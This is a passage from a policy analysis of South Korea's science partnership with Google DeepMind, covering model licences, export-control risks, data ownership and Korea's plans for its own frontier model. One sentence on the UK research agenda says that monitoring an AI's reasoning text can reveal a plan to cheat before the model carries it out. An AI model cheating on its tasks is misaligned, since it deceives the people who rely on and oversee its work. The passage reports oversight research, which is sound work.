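DeepMind's published safeguards against scientific errors are mostly features of its tools, such as AlphaFold's confidence scores and the agent in AI co-scientist that looks for errors. The ministry plans quality standards for laboratory data, and its AI research contest requires logs of AI use. Extending that requirement to everything on the Center's platform would let other scientists trace a bad result to the model that produced it. This is work for the Center more than for the Institute, because the Frontier Safety Framework covers severe harm, not ordinary scientific errors.

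### How does the British agreement compare?

DeepMind has tested its most capable models with the UK AI Security Institute since November 2023. In December 2025, the two signed a separate MOU on safety research as part of DeepMind's wider partnership with the British government. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes the MOU.

| Question | DeepMind and the UK institute | DeepMind and the Korean Institute | Anthropic and the Korean Institute |
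|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Since 2023 | Talks about methods | Evaluations of models and agents |
| Subjects | Monitoring AI reasoning, effects on well-being, effects on the economy | Safety frameworks and safeguards | Misuse in Korean, cyberattacks and defense |
| What they share | DeepMind's models, data and ideas | Not specified | Expertise and information on cyber threats |
| Publications | Joint reports and papers | Not specified | Not specified |

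The research on AI reasoning looks at the text a model produces while it works through a problem, which can reveal a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. In the economic research, experts will score simulated work tasks to help predict effects on jobs. The third subject is whether a model can harm a user's well-being even when it follows instructions correctly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* doesn't list this subject among the initial research areas, so even a fairly specific agreement can leave some doubt about who will do what.

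The British institute is several times larger than Korea's and had worked with DeepMind for two years before their research agreement. Korea wouldn't gain much by copying the British list, which includes neither biology nor laboratory robots. A better first project might be to test AI co-scientist with dangerous research goals written in Korean, before Korean laboratories connect it to their equipment. The Korean institute's researchers could write the goals, DeepMind could provide access, and they could publish the refusal rate without revealing the goals.

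## Does the partnership make Korea dependent on Google?

Korean science already depended on Google to some extent before the MOU, because tens of thousands of researchers used AlphaFold. The agreement could deepen that dependence. It could also help the ministry get better terms than Google offers everyone else, though neither side has announced any such terms.

In February, two months before it signed with Google, the Ministry of Science and ICT (과학기술정보통신부) was treating the company more as a competitor than as a partner. Its draft strategy cited Google's GraphCast and AlphaFold 3 as a reason to hurry, and it planned Korean models in six fields: biology, materials, batteries, chips and displays, earth science, and mathematics. The ministry wanted the biology model to cover everything from molecules to tissues, and the materials model to predict mechanical, magnetic, electrical, chemical,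 thermal and optical properties together.

The two policies can coexist, since a laboratory can use AlphaFold today while a Korean institute builds its own tools. The ministry's longer-term goal is sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that a country builds and controls itself. Korea can reach that goal without replacing every foreign tool, but enough of its tools must keep working if a foreign supplier withdraws.

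### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The US government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

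Korea got no exemption as an ally. *AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"…'소버린 AI'에 사활 거는 이유* (심, 2026) describes the order as the first time the United States had extended its technology controls from chips to AI models. It also quotes Bae's warning that a country without its own AI will end up depending on someone else. The immediate damage was probably small, because few Korean laboratories could have built much around models that new. A similar order in 2030 would do more damage if a foreign model were choosing the experiments in every self-driving laboratory.

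Korean commentators drew different lessons. 이 (2026), in *'AI 주권'시대...K-AI 생태계 구축 전략 시급*, called for an urgent strategy to build a Korean AI ecosystem. 남 (2026), in *[비욘드IT] "몰래 추적하고 성능까지 바꿨다"…통제 불가능한 해외 AI 리스크*, also worried about ordinary commercial behavior, such as companies quietly reducing a model's performance or stopping a service without notice. In the weekly Hankyoreh 21, 김 warned that patriotic talk of AI competition can hide the loss of people's data rights and of democratic control. A Korean model could have that problem as easily as an American one. All three were writing about AI policy in general. The DeepMind agreement itself seems to have attracted little criticism.

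The June order didn't affect Google. But a Korean laboratory that uses AlphaGenome contracts with Google LLC, an American company, even though DeepMind is based in London. A similar order covering Gemini would immediately stop AI co-scientist. Researchers could technically keep running AlphaFold and AlphaGenome on their own machines, but AlphaGenome's terms exclude anyone whom export controls prohibit from using it.

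### What do the licenses allow?

The worry about access has the best support, because the terms for several of Google's models give Google control. The table covers the four systems most relevant to the partnership and lists two versions of WeatherNext separately because they work differently.

| System | How users get it | Research | Commercial use | If Google ends access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
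| AlphaFold 3 | Copy of the model on request, or a limited website | Free for non-commercial organizations | No | Copies run locally, but Google decides who gets one |
| AlphaGenome | Downloaded model | Free for non-commercial organizations | No | Users whose rights Google terminates must delete it |
| WeatherNext 2 | Downloaded model | Yes | Weather agencies may use it for real forecasts | Copies run locally |
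| WeatherNext 3 | Forecasts through Google's cloud | Past data open to all; live forecasts may exclude Korea | Same | New forecasts stop |
| AI co-scientist | Online service | No public terms for the Korean partnership | No public terms for the Korean partnership | Service stops |

Academic access to AlphaFold 3 is easy in practice. On its request form, Google DeepMind promises an answer within two or three business days, though Google can refuse anyone. Universities, research institutes and government bodies qualify, so Korea's 23 government-funded institutes should too. Companies don't qualify, and an institute can't use the model for research on a company's behalf. AlphaFold 2 had no such restriction on companies when AlphaFold 3 came out.

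Anyone can also reuse AlphaFold 3's code under an open license, according to Google DeepMind's software page. But the code needs the trained model parameters to make useful predictions, and those are still under the restrictive terms.

These limits could affect K-Moonshot's drug mission. Suppose a group at Kyungpook National University uses AlphaGenome to find a promising drug target, and a start-up wants to develop the drug. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) would bar the group from giving its predictions to the start-up. The group could publish them in a paper, but the start-up's competitors could read it too. The university would also need legal advice before patenting the target, because Google forbids use "in connection with any commercial activities".

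The free licenses therefore do much more to help Korean scientists write highly cited papers than to meet K-Moonshot's other goal, ten blockbuster drugs. They don't cover developing drugs from the model's predictions, so companies would need a separate agreement with Google or a different model for that.

The terms also restrict the planned Korean biology model. Its developers can't use AlphaFold 3's predictions to train a similar model of molecular structure, although DeepMind itself trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from AlphaFold 2. Google also treats any model trained to imitate AlphaGenome as a derivative, subject to the same non-commercial terms. Korean developers can still train on laboratory measurements, which is slower and more expensive but leaves them free to license the resulting model.

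Google can end a user's right to use AlphaGenome at any time, even if the user hasn't broken the terms. The user must then delete the model, its predictions and anything substantially derived from those predictions, even though Google doesn't claim to own the original predictions. Google probably wouldn't do this to a Korean university without cause, but an institute that plans to build a public database from the predictions should still ask for an exception first.

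A Korean company that can't get AlphaFold 3 has other options for predicting protein structures. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion released one of them, Boltz-2, in 2025. It can do much of what AlphaFold 3 does, and it allows commercial use. Such alternatives also make it harder for Google to charge a very high price.

### Is Korea still on the restricted list?

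Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025) bars people who live in South Korea from using live WeatherNext data and bars anyone from making the data available there. The list of restricted countries also includes Japan, Indonesia, Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

Google gives no reason for these terms. Security is an unlikely reason for Japan and South Korea, and local rules on who may issue weather forecasts seem a better guess. The terms would have prevented the Korean grid operator from using WeatherNext's live forecasts to plan for the next day's solar power, one of the uses that DeepMind offered to explore in April 2026.

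The terms date from June 2025 and may have changed. On a newer licensing page, Google applies the live-data terms to data for the future and the past hour, rather than the past 48 hours. Older data is open for any use, including commercial use. That helps a researcher checking last week's forecasts against Korean rain gauges, but a forecast for tomorrow still falls under the live terms. It is unclear whether South Korea is still on the list.

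The Korea Meteorological Administration can avoid the problem by running WeatherNext 2 itself. To use the newer model, it would need Google to remove Korea from the list or grant a written exception. Asking for an exception would be a good early test of the partnership, because Google would give up very little by granting one and the result would be easy to see.

The 2025 terms also allow Google to change or discontinue the live data at its sole discretion. The data were free, but Google could introduce "reasonable fees" with one month's notice. A public institute that plans its budget a year ahead could have trouble finding the money in a month. If a forecasting error caused damage, Google's total liability would be limited to $500.

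### Who would own the data and the results?

The ministry listed the "utilization of scientific data" (Asia Business Daily's translation) among the areas of cooperation. That could mean that DeepMind's engineers help clean a dataset that never leaves its institute, or that the institutes hand over decades of unpublished measurements to train Google's next model. Neither the ministry's account nor Google DeepMind's post makes clear which.

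The second possibility would be a bad deal for Korea unless it got something substantial in return. Suppose the Korea Institute of Materials Science gives Google 4,000 records of magnets that failed, and a Gemini model learns from them which compositions to avoid. A magnet maker in any other country could then buy access to the same model. Korea would have paid for the experiments, and it would be very hard to remove what the model had learned.

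There is no public evidence that a Korean institute has given DeepMind any data under the MOU. Such sharing is a reasonable worry and can't be ruled out, because the MOU's text is unpublished and an agreement this general would normally leave data terms to later contracts. Those contracts should specify what Google may use the data for, whether that includes training models, and when Google must delete the data. The same terms should cover what scientists type into AI co-scientist, since a good research question can be as valuable as a dataset.

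Ownership of joint inventions is also undecided. Under Korea's Patent Act, each co-owner of a patent may normally use the invention without asking the other, but needs the other's consent to license it. That default would favor Google. If an institute and Google jointly patented a way to design better chips, Google could use it in its own chips, while the institute, which doesn't sell chips, would need Google's consent to license it to a Korean company. The two sides can agree on different terms, but they have to do so in each project's contract, preferably before anyone invents anything.

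The concern about losing talent has the least support so far. A student who does well in a DeepMind internship may take a job in London instead of returning to a lower-paying Korean institute. But the internships are still only a possibility, and DeepMind could recruit the same student without an MOU. A Google campus in Seoul might even keep a few people in the country who would otherwise leave, though the institutes could still lose them to Google.

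### What does the ministry offer companies?

The February draft lists fairly generous incentives for companies that join K-Moonshot. They would get priority use of national research data, large experimental facilities and public GPUs, including those in the new supercomputer. The ministry would fund research projects and favor these companies for later trials and commercial projects. It would also support subscriptions to their services and give them first use of successful results and a share of the intellectual property.

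In return, AI and computing companies would contribute models, cloud services and data expertise. Companies in fields such as drugs or robotics would supply problems and data from their own work, and turn the results into products. The ministry planned to ask companies whether they were interested, collect letters of intent and then sign an MOU with each. It intended to approach the teams in its national AI model contest, members of the software industry association KOSA, and companies connected to the missions.

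DeepMind also has an MOU with the ministry, but there is no public sign that DeepMind went through this process or gets any of these benefits. The draft does not bar foreign companies, so the question is open.

Google would benefit more from some of the incentives than from others. It hardly needs Korea's GPUs, and would gain much more from priority access to the institutes' data. Support for subscriptions could be the most direct benefit, because the Korean government would be helping its scientists pay for Google services such as AI co-scientist. The subscriptions might be worth the money, but they should go through the same competition as any other purchase.

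### What does Google get?

Google gains users, and some of them will become customers. Google Cloud (2025) was offering earlier WeatherNext models to power companies, retailers and manufacturers a year before the MOU. Google delivers WeatherNext 3 through its own data services, such as BigQuery and Earth Engine. Forecasters can start quickly with these services, but if they build a warning system around them, they would have to rebuild part of it to leave, even if no one intended that dependence.

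The April visit was also a business trip. The day after the signing, Hassabis met the heads of Samsung Electronics, SK, Hyundai Motor and LG. A day later, DeepMind held a closed roundtable with 17 companies, including the internet company Kakao and the retailer GS Retail, according to Financial News. Hassabis described Korea's chips and robotics as essential for more general AI. Samsung and SK hynix make the fast memory that AI chips need, and Google designs its own AI chips. Hyundai controls the robot maker Boston Dynamics, which was also on Hassabis's list of meetings.

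MLex's *South Korean president urges global AI norms, deepens ties with DeepMind* (2026) reports that President Lee also urged DeepMind to become a core partner in Korea's planned Global AI Hub. A science partnership is a cheap way for Google to be on good terms with a government that is about to spend heavily on AI, in a country whose companies Google needs.

Korea has some leverage because Google can't easily replace Korean memory chips. But the chips belong to Samsung and SK hynix, which want to sell as many as they can, so the ministry can't offer the chips in exchange for better terms on AlphaFold.

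### Why sign anyway?

The simplest argument for the partnership is that biologists can use AlphaFold now, while the ministry's program for scientific models runs until 2029. If Korea had refused to sign, they would still be using AlphaFold on the same public terms, but without a working group in which to ask for better terms.

Korean researchers would also learn from working closely with these systems and the people who built them. Someone who has spent a year finding out where AlphaGenome fails is better prepared to build a Korean alternative. This benefit depends on the exchanges and joint projects taking place, because researchers would learn much less from just downloading a model.

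The ministry has other partners, which should strengthen its position with each of them. AMD has agreed to explore computers that combine its processors with Korean AI chips, so that Korea doesn't depend on a single vendor. AMD also plans a research center in Korea and would explore giving scientists computing time. Most of these plans are as tentative as DeepMind's offer, though AMD and the ministry plan a steering committee to review progress.

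Nvidia's agreements are mainly with universities and companies. In July 2026 it announced a joint laboratory with KAIST for AI agents and committed to funding and training Korean researchers for several years, according to NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future*. It is also planning a center at Seoul National University whose subjects include AI for science. DeepMind named the same two universities as its first partners, so both will be able to compare offers. Part of the work will use Nvidia's open models, which researchers can download and change.

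OpenAI (2025) called Korea's combination of its own AI and foreign partnerships "both pragmatic and visionary". OpenAI is one of those partners and would benefit from the policy, but the argument is still sound because a country that can switch suppliers doesn't have to accept a bad price from any of them.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and AMD are all American. Having five suppliers protects Korea if one of them raises its prices, but it offers much less protection against an order from the US government, which could apply to all five on the same day. Korea needs models it can run itself to protect against such an order.

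### Building a Korean model

Bae made this case about two weeks after he signed the MOU. At a meeting of a new strategy council on 13 May, he complained that people kept asking whether Korea would join Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organizations use its Mythos model to secure their software. He argued that the better question was whether Korea could build a model on the level of Mythos. Jinwoo Shin, a professor at KAIST, thought it could do so within two or three years if it concentrated its investment. Both remarks are in Asia Business Daily's *Baek Gung-hoon*, whose title misspells the minister's name. Bae also told reporters that the government was still trying to join Glasswing, so he was open to using foreign models in the meantime.

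The government had already launched a contest for a national foundation model in 2025. The aim is a model that Korean organizations can train, change and run without a foreign laboratory, as SemiAnalysis explains. By October three teams were left, and the ministry planned to choose two finalists by the end of 2026. Each is to get 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister, acknowledged that the contest left a stigma on the companies that lost.

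The ministry now wants to pool resources as well. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in building a frontier model, one close to the best in the world, starting in 2027. That was half of its 9.4 trillion won request for AI, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). Instead of giving grants, the state would take shares, possibly in a new company, and the companies involved would have to match its money. The two contest finalists could join the project or focus on models for particular industries.

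*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. This is more modest and more realistic than matching Mythos. But Korean institutes can already download Chinese open models and run them on their own computers, so a Korean model would have to be better in Korean, safer for sensitive work or easier to adapt to justify the cost. Another good reason to build one is to keep the people who know how, since Chinese companies may stop giving their best models away.

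About 3.9 trillion won of the state's money, or 83%, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. Korea would therefore reduce its dependence on American models by buying American chips. This still makes sense, because a chip in a Korean data center is much harder to switch off from abroad than an online service. But 10,000 GPUs is a modest number, given that Naver plans about 100,000 on the same Nvidia platform at a single data center.

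The project had no final structure in October, and it is unclear how much of the 4.7 trillion won remained in the budget parliament passed in December. If the project goes ahead and works, the Center could use the Korean model to replace Gemini, but not AlphaFold or WeatherNext. The ministry's six projects for specialized scientific models have only about 0.5% of the money planned for the frontier model. More of the frontier money could go to the science models, where Korea has its own data and Google's licenses leave the clearest gap.
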